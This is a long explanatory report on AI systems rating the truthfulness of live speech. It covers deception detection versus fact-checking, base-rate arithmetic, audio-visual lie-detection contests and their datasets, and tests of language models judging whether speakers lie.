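# Should AI systems publicly rate the truthfulness of live human speech?

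## What a truthfulness rating of live speech measures

A live truthfulness rating is a judgement of a speaker, or of one of the speaker's claims, that an audience sees during the speech or within minutes of it. The speech might be an election debate, a committee hearing, a press conference or a podcast. Human fact-checkers have long published such judgements, but usually hours or days afterwards. Software that transcribes speech and analyses video as it arrives can show a rating before the speaker has finished.

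AI systems rate the truthfulness of live speech in two ways. Deception detection means judging from a speaker's face, voice or wording whether they are saying something they believe to be false. Fact-checking means comparing a claim with evidence to judge whether it is accurate, whatever the speaker believes. These measure different things, and a system can be right about one and wrong about the other, though both may look like a truth score to a viewer.

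### Lying and being wrong

Suppose that a candidate says in a televised debate, "Violent crime has doubled in this city since my opponent became mayor." Whether the candidate is lying depends on what they believe, and whether the claim is accurate depends on what happened in the city, so there are four possible combinations.

| Did violent crime double? | Does the candidate believe it did? | Correct answer on lying | Correct answer on accuracy |
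|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Honest | Supported |
| No | Yes | Honest | False |
| No | No | Lying | False |
| Yes | No | Lying | Supported |

The last row follows from the usual definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out a traditional account with four conditions: a person lies when they make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to someone else, and intend that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. A leader who sincerely announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction is not lying, even if no weapons exist. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. On this account the prisoner lied, although what he said was true.

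Researchers still disagree about whether a statement must be false to count as a lie in the everyday sense. Turri and Turri, in *Lying, Fast and Slow*, gave people short stories in which a character says something she believes to be false. When the statement was in fact false, 94% of readers called it a lie, compared with 58% when it was true by luck. *Does lying require objective falsity?* reports three further experiments that support the opposite conclusion, that the everyday concept does not require falsity. More important for a rating system, Turri and Turri also found that people who read that a speaker was "lying" strongly inferred that the statement was false. Many viewers would therefore take a "lie" label on the crime sentence to mean that its claim about the city's crime figures was false, but a system that analyses faces has no data on those figures.

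Newsrooms faced this problem before AI developers did. In January 2017, listeners asked why the NPR reporter Mary Louise Kelly had described remarks by Donald Trump as untrue without calling him a liar. She answered that a lie requires intent, and that she could compare his words with the facts but could not see into his head (NPR, 2017). The New York Times did use the word "lie" in a headline about Trump's repeated claim that millions of illegal votes had cost him the popular vote. Reporters can sometimes find good evidence of intent, such as an email showing that staff had given the candidate the correct crime figures that morning. But finding such an email takes time, and the debate footage would not contain it.

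In large samples of political speech, too, sincerity does not always go with accuracy. *Beyond Honesty* distinguishes "belief-speaking", which means sincerely expressing one's views, accurate or not, from "fact-speaking", which means seeking accurate information and updating on it. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2023), the same team's study of tweets by members of the US Congress, linked a 10% increase in belief-speaking language among Republicans to a drop of 12.8 points in the quality score of the sources they shared. It found no such link among Democrats, and more fact-speaking went with better sources in both parties. The study is observational, and it measured wording, which is only a rough guide to what a politician believes. Still, it gives little reason to treat sincere-sounding language as a sign of accuracy.

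Some speech fits neither half of the distinction well. A person can mislead with true statements. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a woman's boyfriend asks if she has seen her ex this week, and she truthfully replies that her ex has been ill for two weeks, without mentioning that she had a date with him the night before. On the traditional account she has not lied. A speaker who doesn't care whether a claim is true is also neither lying nor sincerely mistaken. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, reports a study in which people were more likely to believe false information from an indifferent speaker than from a liar. When people lie about their own opinions, fact-checkers have no outside evidence to compare the claim with. Vrij (2026), in *Assessing lying about opinions*, considers people who claim to think that a Conservative government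 did what was best for the country when they think the opposite.

### What each kind of system needs to know

For the crime sentence, a lie detector has to determine whether the candidate believed it while saying it, so the police records are irrelevant. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the typical inputs in a contest they organised for research teams, described in *SVC 2025*. The teams received measurements of facial movement, gaze and emotional expression, along with images of the sound frequencies in each speaker's voice. For every clip, their systems had to produce a probability between 0 and 1 that the speaker was being deceptive, and the organisers counted 0.5 or more as a lie. Language models that look for signs of lying in a transcript are also lie detectors, but their only input is wording. On a debate broadcast, the audience would see a score attached to the speaker.

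A fact-checker doesn't need to see the candidate. In a book chapter on AI fact-checking, Donghee Shin lists the main steps as claim detection, evidence retrieval, stance classification and explanation generation. For live speech, a system would first transcribe the audio, then pick out the candidate's sentence about crime, search for crime statistics, decide whether they support or contradict the sentence, and write a line or two explaining why. The audience would see a verdict on the claim, such as supported, false, misleading or not verifiable.

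Getting the right statistics can be difficult. A real claim much like the crime sentence, that violent crime in South Bend, Indiana, had doubled while Pete Buttigieg was mayor, circulated on Facebook in February 2020. *Violent crime in South Bend did not double during Pete Buttigieg's time* (Kertscher, 2020), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated the claim Mostly False. The FBI's figures for the city show 744 violent crimes in 2011, the year before Buttigieg took office, 622 in 2012, and more than 1,000 every year from 2016 to 2018. But in 2016, on the FBI's advice, the police began counting incidents in which someone showed or implied a weapon as aggravated assaults. The FBI warned that the later figures were not comparable with the earlier ones. Anyone who read the FBI's table but missed the warning could have repeated the claim in good faith, and software that retrieved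 the table without the warning would have made the same mistake.

A system checking the crime sentence would have to choose a start year for "since my opponent became mayor" and choose between counts and rates, and different reasonable choices could lead to different verdicts. *Ortt's claim about rising crime needs context* (Ramos, 2025) examined a claim that there had been more crime in New York under Governor Kathy Hochul, who took office in August 2021. Both the number of crimes and the rate per resident had risen since 2021, but only the number had risen since 2022, Hochul's first full year. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True.

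The speaker also hints that the opponent caused the rise in crime. Gigafact's *Does a city leader’s political affiliation have an effect on crime rates?* (2026) cites a study of 400 US cities in which electing a Democrat instead of a Republican as mayor had no detectable effect on crime. That result is about parties, so it can't show whether one particular mayor affected crime. It does suggest that an unqualified "supported", based on the numbers alone, could leave viewers with a less accurate picture than they had before, and the label "misleading" is meant for such cases.

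### The ways a rating can fail

A false accusation is a truthful speaker rated as lying, or an accurate claim rated as false. A missed falsehood is a lie or false claim that is rated as true or not rated at all. The word "accusation" fits the lying case especially well because, as Bond and DePaulo (2006) point out in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, calling a statement a lie implies that the speaker is a liar. They cite a study in which college students rated 555 personality traits and put being a liar at the bottom. Wrongly rating the crime sentence as false also does harm, but the candidate can still claim to have made an honest mistake.

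To count either error, testers need ground truth, which means a correct answer to score the system against and a way to establish it. For the crime sentence, this would be the crime figures, properly read. Ground truth is much harder to get for lies. One dataset that Lin and colleagues used has 121 clips from real trials, labeled according to the trial outcomes, so a mistaken verdict would produce a wrong label. Researchers can avoid that by telling volunteers when to lie, but then the volunteers have little at stake. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, found both weaknesses throughout the polygraph literature. It also noted that people asked vague questions may believe they are lying when their answers are factually true.

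A system abstains when it gives no true-or-false verdict because the evidence does not settle the claim. In February 2026 Trump said that the US crime rate was the lowest since 1900. Jacobson (2026), in *Is Donald Trump right that the U.S. crime rate is at its lowest*, found that murder, violent crime and property crime were at their lowest rates in decades, but could not establish whether they were at a 125-year low. PolitiFact rated the claim Half-True. A system could reasonably confirm that the rates were the lowest in decades and abstain on whether they were the lowest since 1900.

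Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the results. Of the claims that a well-calibrated system rates 90% likely to be false, about 90% are false. An auditor can check this only with a large set of past ratings of claims whose truth is now known. Calibration alone does not make a rating useful. If a fifth of the statements in a debate were lies, a system that gave every statement a 20% chance of being a lie would be perfectly calibrated but would not help viewers tell which ones were lies.

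### Why the base rate matters so much

That fifth is a base rate, the share of statements in the rated speech that are actually lies, or false. It strongly affects how likely a flagged statement is to be a lie, or false.

If 20 of 100 statements are lies, a detector that is right 60% of the time on both lies and truths flags 12 of the lies and 32 of the truthful statements. Only 27% of its 44 flags are correct, and the rest are false accusations. (The winning entry in the 2025 contest reached 62% accuracy.) At 90% accuracy, the detector would flag 18 lies and 8 truthful statements, so 69% of its flags would be correct.

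In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of lies that the detector catches and *t* the share of truths that it passes, the proportion of flags that are correct is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*)). The same two detectors give very different results as the base rate changes:

| Lies per 100 statements | Correct flags, 60% detector | Correct flags, 90% detector |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 32% |
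| 20 | 27% | 69% |
| 50 | 60% | 90% |

The formula applies equally to fact-checking, with false claims in the place of lies.

In a more extreme case, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, taking a polygraph test more accurate than the evidence supports. With the threshold low enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,606 people fail the test, and 1,598 of them are loyal. Raising the threshold cuts the failures to 41, but then 8 of the 10 spies pass. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a more accurate test reduces both. Even so, the National Research Council found that the base rate mattered far more than either the threshold or the accuracy of the test. In another of its examples, 81% of the people who fail a test are deceptive when half of those tested are deceptive, but only 0.4% of those who fail the same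 test are deceptive when one in a thousand of those tested is.

Nobody has a reliable count of the lies in a typical political debate, so the 20 in 100 above is only an assumption. Without a reliable base rate, anyone who displays a lie score cannot know how often its flags will be wrong.

### How well people do unaided

The accuracy of unaided human viewers is the natural baseline for a truthfulness rating. Bond and DePaulo combined 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time with no aids or training. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Fewer than one in seven groups averaged above 60%, and the best group reached 73%. The result has held up in newer work with money at stake. In *Why Don’t People Lie More?*, paid viewers did little better than chance at judging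 200 videos in which students told the truth or lied about a news event.

The gap between 61% and 47% comes from a tendency to assume honesty. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, explains it with truth-default theory, which holds that people do not consider whether a statement is true unless something triggers doubt. He regards fact-checking as the gold standard for judging accuracy once doubt has arisen. The assumption of honesty is often sensible. In the example with 20 lies, a viewer who believed everything would be right 80 times out of 100 and accuse nobody, but would miss every lie. A viewer with the average hit rates from Bond and DePaulo would be right about 58 times, and only 23% of their accusations would be correct.

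This also affects how to read the 54%. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges, exactly half of the statements were lies, which is probably far from the mix in most real conversation. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues) reports three experiments in which people's accuracy rose steadily with the share of honest messages. A claim that a system "beats humans" therefore means little without the share of lies in the test and separate accuracy figures for lies and truths.

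Human errors also fall unevenly across speakers. The meta-analysis *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence, and Bond and DePaulo found that speakers look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. A candidate in a televised debate wants very much to be believed, and if the candidate is also nervous and stumbles over the crime sentence, viewers may well suspect a lie, regardless of what the candidate believes or what the police figures show.

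## Systems that look for lies in faces and voices

People are poor at reading faces and voices, but cameras and microphones record far more than a viewer notices, and several research groups are training software to find lies in the recordings. The most useful public evidence on how well this works comes from two contests, SVC 2025 and SVC 2026, named after the Subtle Visual Computing workshops. Each team trained a system on clips of people lying and telling the truth, then used it to score test clips without knowing which ones showed lies. The contests were small (SVC offered the 2025 winner $500), and a large company with private data might do better.

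### From a clip to a score

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, published the design that the organisers gave every team as a starting point. It takes 64 still images of the speaker's face from each clip, and an image-recognition network turns them into a list of numbers. From the same images, a program called OpenFace produces 35 numbers for muscle movements, such as a blink or a pull at the corner of the lips, and 8 for the direction of the gaze. Another program, EmoNet, produces 7 for emotion: five for types of expression, one for how pleasant the emotion looks and one for how intense it looks.

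The system turns the voice into a spectrogram, an image that plots pitch against time and uses brightness to show loudness. A second image network processes this image much as the first processes the face. A strained voice changes the spectrogram, but so does a different microphone or a noisy room.

The system then combines the face, the behaviour measurements and the voice into one score between 0 and 1, a step known as fusion. In score fusion, the system scores each of them separately and averages the results. In feature fusion, it joins their lists of numbers before scoring, so it can respond to combinations, such as a broad smile with a tense voice.

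These systems learn from labeled clips rather than from a programmed list of signs of lying. During training, a system scores a clip, compares the score with the clip's label, and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the difference. Over many rounds, any measurable feature that tends to go with the label gains weight, whether or not it has anything to do with lying.

Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, describe a newer variation, which won the 2026 contest. Their system converts the muscle and emotion measurements into sentences, using words such as "elevated" for unusually high values. A language model then writes a paragraph about the speaker's behaviour and estimates their mental effort, conflicting emotions and suppressed emotion. The team argued that this way the system doesn't have to learn what a raised lip corner means from a few hundred clips.

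### The clips and their labels

Whoever assembles a training set has to decide which speakers were lying. The best-known collection, the 121 courtroom clips, shows 56 people in clips averaging 28 seconds. The clips come from sources including the trial of Jodi Arias, exoneration testimony from the Innocence Project, and statements by defendants in television crime programmes. Even a correct verdict is a crude way to label a single clip, because a guilty defendant also says many true things.

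Bag-of-Lies has more reliable labels and lower stakes. Its 35 volunteers each looked at 6 to 10 pictures and chose whether to describe each one honestly. The Miami University Deception Detection Database, or MU3D, contains four 45-second videos of each of 80 people. Each volunteer spoke honestly about someone they liked and someone they disliked, then pretended to like a person they disliked and to dislike a person they liked.

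The Box of Lies dataset comes from a game on *The Tonight Show* in which Jimmy Fallon and a guest take turns describing a hidden object, truthfully or not, while the other guesses whether it's a lie. Lin and colleagues, who organised the 2025 contest, count 862 lies among its 1,049 utterances. A program that always answered "lie" would be right 82% of the time.

Two newer collections also come from television. DOLOS has 1,675 clips from a British comedy show in which guests tell unlikely stories about themselves and the opposing team guesses whether they are true. In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assembled T4-Deception from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian editions of *To Tell the Truth*. On the show, three contestants claim the same identity and two are lying, so two thirds of the clips show someone lying.

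| Collection | Speakers | Clips | Lies | Basis of the label | Score for always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom clips | 56 | 121 | 61 | Trial outcome | 50% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 35 | 325 | 162 | Speaker's own choice | 50% |
| MU3D | 80 | 320 | 160 | Researchers' instructions | 50% |
| Box of Lies | 26 | 1,049 | 862 | Rules of the game | 82% |
| DOLOS | 213 | 1,675 | 899 | Answer revealed on the show | 54% |
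| T4-Deception | 1,695 | 1,695 | 1,130 | Answer revealed on the show | 67% |

None of the six comes from a political debate or a press conference. Except for those in court, the speakers risked little more than losing a game.

### What the contest scores mean

Twenty-one teams finished the 2025 contest. The best reached 62.4% accuracy with an F1 of 43.9, ahead of teams at 60.4% (F1 57.0) and 58.9% (F1 45.3). F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged clips that are lies with the share of lies the system flags. A system that misses most lies gets a low F1 even if its accuracy is fairly high.

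Whether 62.4% beats chance depends on what was in the final test. Lin, Mai and colleagues (2025), whose system came second, report in *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* that the organisers sampled the final clips from DOLOS and another collection, MDPE. They trained on both collections for that stage, so the final tested their system on new clips from familiar settings. A cross-domain test would have used recordings from a setting absent from training.

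The organisers did not say how many clips in the final were lies, but the scores narrow it down. The top three accuracies match 374, 362 and 353 correct answers out of 599, to six decimal places. If *c* is the number of lies a system catches and *e* is its total number of errors, F1 equals 2*c* / (2*c* + *e*). The winner made 225 errors, so its F1 of 43.9% means it caught 88 lies and correctly identified 286 truthful clips. The same calculation gives 157 lies and 205 truthful clips for the runner-up.

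The test set must therefore have held at least 157 lies and at least 286 truthful clips, which puts the share of lies between 26% and 52%. Answering "truthful" every time would have scored somewhere between 48% and 74%. The winning 62.4% could be well above that or well below it. The winner also caught at most 56% of the lies. (The organisers coded truthful clips as 1 and lies as 0, so their software may have computed F1 for the truths instead. In that case the same range applies to answering "lie" every time.)

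The first round in 2025 used Box of Lies, but the 82% figure isn't the right comparison there either. Guo and colleagues found that the show's camera often cut away, so the face on screen did not match the voice, and they kept only 101 usable clips. The runner-up's best first-round score, 63.37%, equals 64 right out of 101, which suggests that the organisers used this cleaned version, whose share of lies is unclear. With so few clips, chance could shift a score by about 10 points in either direction.

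In 2026 the winner did much better, with 71.4% accuracy and an F1 of 63.9. The next two teams reached 57.6% and 57.2%, with F1 scores of 7.7 and 11.3. Zhu and colleagues say that the first round used 382 DOLOS clips but do not describe the final set. By the same arithmetic as before, answering "truthful" every time would have scored between 56% and 75%. The second and third teams caught at most about one lie in ten, and they beat that constant answer by less than two points, if at all.

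The winning system of 2026 caught at least 57% of the lies and wrongly flagged between 18% and 38% of the truthful clips, depending on the mix of lies and truths. If it performed as well in the earlier example of a debate where 20 of every 100 statements are lies, about four in ten of its flags would be correct. The rise from 62% to 71% between the two contests is a poor measure of a year's progress because the two finals may have used different clips.

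### Scores in a new setting

Guo and colleagues ran the test that matters more for live rating, training systems on one or more collections and testing them on a different one. Systems that combined face and voice reached a best average accuracy of 58.6% after training on one collection and 59.1% after training on several. A training method they designed for the purpose raised it to 59.7%. Individual results varied widely. One voice-only system, trained on Bag-of-Lies and MU3D, scored 69% on the courtroom clips and 43% on Box of Lies.

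*DecepGPT*, released in March 2026, is a language model that Huang and colleagues trained on video and audio. It writes a short report listing the visual cues, the vocal cues, its reasoning and a verdict. It scored 87.8% on the courtroom clips, but averaged only 60.1% on three other collections (DOLOS, Bag-of-Lies and MU3D) when the test collection was new to it. Comparing those two scores exaggerates the effect of a new setting, because they come from different collections. On the same three collections, it averaged 66% when it had trained on clips from the collection it was tested on, so the drop was about 6 points.

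The 60.1% is a real improvement over guessing, because giving the same answer every time scores between 50% and 54% on each of the three collections. It is also somewhat above the 54% that unaided people average, though those people judged different clips. On *To Tell the Truth*, the system did worse than giving the same answer every time. It averaged 62.6% when trained and tested on the same country's edition, and 57.7% when tested on a different country's. Always answering "lie" would have scored 66.7%, and none of the 16 combinations of training and test country reached that.

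The courtroom clips differ from the other collections, and they also produce the highest scores. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) tested one fairly simple video-only network, which scored 82.1% on the courtroom clips and 54.1% on MU3D. Perhaps people on trial show more signs of lying than volunteers do, but a system can also score well on a small set of clips by learning patterns unrelated to lying.

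One of those things is the speaker's identity. The 121 clips show 56 people, and many speakers appear more than once. Miah and colleagues split their clips into four parts with the same balance of lies and truths, trained on three and tested on the fourth. That balancing does not by itself keep all of one person's clips in the same part. If a defendant appears in both training and test clips and most of their clips are labelled as lies, a system can get the right answer by recognising the face, without detecting anything about honesty. A few speakers have clips of both kinds, which weakens this shortcut but doesn't remove it.

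Another possible shortcut is the recording. Exoneration testimony is labelled truthful, so any feature that sets those recordings apart, such as lighting, camera angle or background noise, also predicts the label. Miah and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether many detectors find real patterns of deception or rely on statistical shortcuts, and Huang and colleagues blame small datasets for the same problem. Neither team has shown how much of the courtroom score comes from shortcuts. A fair check would keep each speaker and each source of footage in either the training data or the test data, not both.

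Lin, Mai and colleagues showed that recording conditions strongly affect a clip's features. When they plotted voice features from six collections, each collection formed an almost completely separate cluster. The face images overlapped more, and the measurements of muscle movement and emotion overlapped most, although their average values still differed between collections. Software can tell which collection a voice comes from much more easily than whether the speaker is lying.

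To fix this, they added a component that guesses which collection a clip comes from, and trained the rest of the system to make those guesses fail. Along with several related adjustments, this raised accuracy in the 2025 final from 54.9% to 60.4%. The method needs recordings from the new setting in advance, but they don't have to be labeled. A broadcaster could supply footage of earlier debates, but not of a first-time debater or a new studio.

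Lies are also hard to detect because the signals vary greatly from person to person, according to TranSpread's *Teaching machines to catch lies across voice, face, and words* (2026), a news release on a survey of the field. The signals may vary by country too. In the *To Tell the Truth* clips, Huang and colleagues found more hand movement among the Americans and longer pauses among the Vietnamese, although they had only 66 Vietnamese clips. A rating system that learned to treat pauses as suspicious could wrongly flag honest speakers who pause a lot, including people speaking in a second language.

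### Do lies leak out through the face?

The most influential reason to expect that such systems could work comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that emotions produce facial expressions that last a fraction of a second and that people cannot fully suppress. Ekman's website, quoted in The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, calls these micro-expressions an "involuntary emotional leakage" that exposes true feelings. Applied to lying, the argument is that a liar feels something, such as fear of discovery or guilt, and the feeling shows briefly on the face. On this view, a trained observer or a fast enough camera can catch the clash between that expression and the message the liar wants to give.

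Every step can fail. A practised politician may feel no guilt or fear when repeating a familiar false claim, and someone who sincerely believes a false claim has no deception to reveal. A truthful candidate may also be afraid of losing the election or angry at the moderator. Even identifying the emotion perfectly would not establish what caused it.

The theory has some support. Guo and colleagues cite experiments by Warren and others in which leaked emotions that clashed with the speaker's intended message gave useful cues to lying. But a cue that is useful in an experiment may be too weak for judging one speaker. The largest body of evidence comes from *Cues to Deception*, a 2003 review in which Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined research on 158 possible signs. On average, liars gave fewer details, corrected themselves less often, sounded more tense, pressed their lips together more and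 smiled less genuinely. Many of the other signs had little or no connection with lying, and none came close to being reliable.

DePaulo and colleagues also found stronger signs of lying when liars were more motivated to succeed. That could favour using these systems on politicians, but Bond and DePaulo found that honest speakers who are anxious to be believed also look more deceptive. A commentary in The Skeptic, a magazine critical of pseudoscience, argues that there is no compelling evidence for micro-expressions working as Ekman described, or for the training that US airport security staff received in spotting them. Its central objection agrees with the 2003 review.

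Sellers of voice-stress analysers similarly claim that the strain of lying changes the voice in ways a machine can measure. Liars and truthful speakers do differ, on average, in vocal tension. But stress has many causes, and the National Research Council found little or no scientific basis for using these devices in place of the polygraph. Modern software has not done much better. In the cross-domain tests by Guo and colleagues, systems that used only the voice averaged between 53% and 54% after training on one collection. A voice-only system trained on some of the courtroom clips and tested on others reached 76%, the best result of any input, as one would expect if it had learned something about the recordings.

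### The case for more data

Many developers agree that no single sign is reliable, but argue that a system can combine many weak ones. In a news release on the same 2026 survey, Maximum Academic Press gives this as the main argument for using voice, face and words together. In theory, combining signs can improve accuracy. If each sign is right 54% of the time on equal numbers of lies and truths, then under standard statistical assumptions, ten unrelated signs would together be right about 62% of the time, and fifty about 76%.

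Pressed lips, a higher voice and a forced smile may not be unrelated signs of lying. All three may come from the same nervousness, so the second and third would add little to the first. If an honest speaker is also nervous, all three will wrongly suggest a lie.

Developers also want more recordings. Lin, Mai and colleagues call for larger and more diverse datasets, and Lin and colleagues, the 2025 organisers, also suggest using large pretrained models. The call for more data is reasonable, because a system trained on thousands of speakers in dozens of settings can't get far by memorising faces or microphones. So far the gains have been modest. The 2025 runner-up scored 57.4% after training on DOLOS alone, 58.9% with MDPE alone and 60.4% with both. Guo and colleagues' best average rose by about half a point when they trained on several collections instead of one. But even the largest of these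 collections has under 2,000 clips, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI, so the idea hasn't been tested properly.

A convincing result would be accuracy in unfamiliar settings that keeps rising as the training data grow. The developers would have to fix the system and its threshold before the test, then test it on several hundred speakers who are not in the training data. The labels would need better support than a court verdict, such as private messages showing what each speaker believed at the time. The test report would include the share of statements that were lies, how many lies the system caught and how many truthful statements it wrongly flagged. Human viewers would judge the same clips for comparison. For political speech, the speakers should be people defending their own record in public.

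A debate broadcast would also need far higher accuracy than any system achieved in these contests. If 20 in 100 statements are lies and a system catches half of them, it can wrongly flag only about 1.4% of truthful statements for nine in ten of its flags to be correct. The 2026 winner wrongly flagged at least 18% of truthful statements.

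## Language models asked whether a speaker is lying

A broadcaster or anyone else can ask a general-purpose language model whether a speaker is lying, without training a lie detector on courtroom clips or game shows. These models accept text, and some also accept sound and video. They will give a plausible reason for their answer if asked. The answers are right only slightly more often than guesses, and a model's errors can be mostly lies judged true or mostly truths judged false.

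### Gemini as a judge of honesty

Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to judge whether the speaker in each recording was lying and explain why. In some recordings, an interviewer asked players whether they had cheated in a game. In others, people talked about their friends, honestly or not. Higley (2025) reports in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, an account from Markowitz's university, that the experiments used over 19,000 AI judges.

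Across experiments, the researchers gave the model video with sound or sound alone, short or long clips, and sometimes background information about the situation. They also changed the share of speakers who were lying, including one condition meant to match everyday life, where lies are rare. Finally, they gave the model a persona, such as an FBI analyst or a first-year college student. Cohen reports in *Can AI detect when a person is lying* that the persona changed how suspicious the model was but did not make it meaningfully more accurate.

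Gemini did best on the statements about friends, where it was right 57.7% of the time and called 71.7% of the statements truthful. If half of them were lies, that means it recognised about 79% of the truths and 36% of the lies. With the cheating interrogations, it tended to judge people to be lying instead. In one experiment it caught 85.8% of the liars but recognised only 19.5% of the honest people, which would give an accuracy of about 53% on an equal mix of the two.

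Accuracy fell to 42.7% on longer interviews of a little over two minutes, although people score above 70% on the same kind of interview. When the researchers made lies as rare as they are in everyday life, accuracy fell to 15.9%, even though calling every speaker honest would have been right nearly every time.

Suppose a broadcaster ran such a system during a debate, and the error rates from the cheating experiment held for each statement. A candidate who made 30 honest statements would collect about 24 lie flags, and one who told 30 lies would collect about 26. Viewers could not use the flags to tell which candidate was lying, and the honest candidate would have to answer about 24 public accusations, usually after the moderator had moved on. In the earlier example, where 20 of every 100 statements are lies, only 21% of the flags would be correct, compared with 20% if statements were flagged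 at random.

Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people start from belief, predicts nearly the opposite bias for human judges. In the theory, as *The Brunswik Lens Model* describes it, a strong enough trigger, such as several apparent signs of lying, makes people examine the message and then either judge it deceptive or go back to believing it. According to Higley, Markowitz considers the habit of believing useful because constant doubt would take a lot of effort and strain relationships. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* reports McCornack and Levine's finding that warning people about possible deception reduced their bias towards belief but did not remove it.

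Gemini had no such steady default. It usually rated people under interrogation as lying and people talking about friends as truthful, and Markowitz and Levine suggest that the theory may apply only to human judges. Nobody has shown which way a model would lean during a political debate. A debate resembles an interrogation in that a moderator puts an accusation to a candidate, who denies it. If that resemblance matters, honest denials would be at particular risk of being rated as lies.

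### Tests of newer models

Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and far more capable models have replaced it. Some later models make the opposite mistake and believe statements too readily. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) tested models that work through a problem before answering, and found them less inclined than other models to believe statements, but more inclined than people. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 recognized truths well but lies poorly. On live television, these models would accuse fewer honest speakers than Gemini 1.5 Flash but miss more lies.

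In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) followed up their Gemini study by testing four other models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. This time the models were given only text. The 700 statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews about cheating. Across 39,200 judgements, the models averaged 54.6% accuracy, about the same as the 54% that Bond and DePaulo found for people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the most accurate and the most likely to judge a statement truthful.

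The researchers instructed the models to apply one of seven theories of deception. In half of the runs they also supplied relevant passages from the theory's main publications, which made almost no difference to accuracy (54.5% with the passages, 54.6% without). The models called 32% of the statements truthful under the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as a sign of lying, and 88% under truth-default theory. Average accuracy still stayed between 51% and 59% for all seven theories.

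Whoever writes the instructions for a live rating system could therefore raise the share of statements it labels as lies from 12% to 68% without making it much better at detecting lies. A broadcaster could do this by accident, and viewers would have no way of noticing.

Training the models helps somewhat. In *What People Choose Not to Say*, Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts video and sound, on the 121 courtroom clips. Without any training in detecting deception, it got 64 right, or 52.9%. Training on about 25,000 clips from films and from games of Werewolf, in which some players lie to hide their role, raised its score to 75. Further training on courtroom clips raised it to 83, or 68.6%. However, a system may also score higher on this collection by recognising the speaker or the recording.

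None of the models in these tests was its developer's strongest by late 2026. A stronger model might do better by noticing that a candidate's answer contradicts one from an hour earlier, or by knowing the crime figures. But a contradiction can be an honest slip, and knowing the figures shows only whether the claim is accurate. If wording, face and voice contain little information about what a speaker believes, even a more capable model has little evidence to use. Researchers were training much simpler software to find lies in text long before chatbots existed, and its record gives some idea of how much information the wording contains.

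### Twenty-five years of looking for lies in wording

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports, describing 6,136 models, on software that tries to detect lies from a person's words. In a typical study, researchers collect statements whose truth they believe they know, convert the words into numbers, train a model on some of the statements and test it on others. The numbers can be simple counts of certain kinds of word, or longer lists that partly capture a sentence's meaning. Across the 3,653 models whose results could be combined, average accuracy was 74.4% on an equal mix of truths and lies, with a 95% confidence interval from 71.2% to 77.4%.

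Different methods reach similar accuracy. Trained people who score a statement for features such as sensory detail are right about 70% of the time. Interviewers who use techniques that make lying mentally harder reach 71%. Loconte and colleagues infer that detecting lies from words has an accuracy ceiling of 70% to 75%, and think current research practices are unlikely to raise it. But the figure is an average over very different tests, not a proven limit.

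Some of the higher scores may be poor measures of how well models detect lying. A quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A model could tell the reviews apart by learning how the two groups write.

Only 36 of the 289 reports (12%) used statements that researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In another 38%, researchers told people to lie or be honest but could not check what they wrote. In 26%, they inferred the truth from something else, such as a judge's decision or annotators' impressions. The team estimated that, compared with verifiable labels, labels based on unchecked instructions raise measured accuracy by 5.7 points, and labels inferred from evidence such as court decisions lower it by 5.2.

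Researchers had tested only 24% of the models on an independent collection of statements. In those tests, accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower on average, and some models did no better than chance. For instance, one trained to recognise false opinions failed on false statements about people's plans.

Newer technology hardly changed the results. Mid-sized language models that researchers had trained further on examples of lies beat simpler statistical models by 3.5 points, while large language models did 1.2 points worse than the simpler ones. However, only 12 reports in the combined analysis tested large language models, and researchers had mostly prompted these models instead of training them. The search for studies also stopped at the end of 2025. The review therefore shows that model size alone did not raise accuracy, but it leaves open whether careful training of a 2026 model would.

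Loconte and colleagues argue that computer models are still the best method available because they outperform unaided people, match the slow manual methods, and can process far more statements. They also cite experiments in which people made the results worse when they could overrule a fairly accurate model. Anyone who has to judge honesty from a written statement alone, with no evidence to check, should probably prefer a tested model to a hunch.

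The models' advantage over people is smaller than the gap between their 74% and people's 54%. The models learned from labelled examples, usually from the same collection as the test, while the people in the 54% average had no training. People also do better under good conditions, as in the interviews where they score above 70%.

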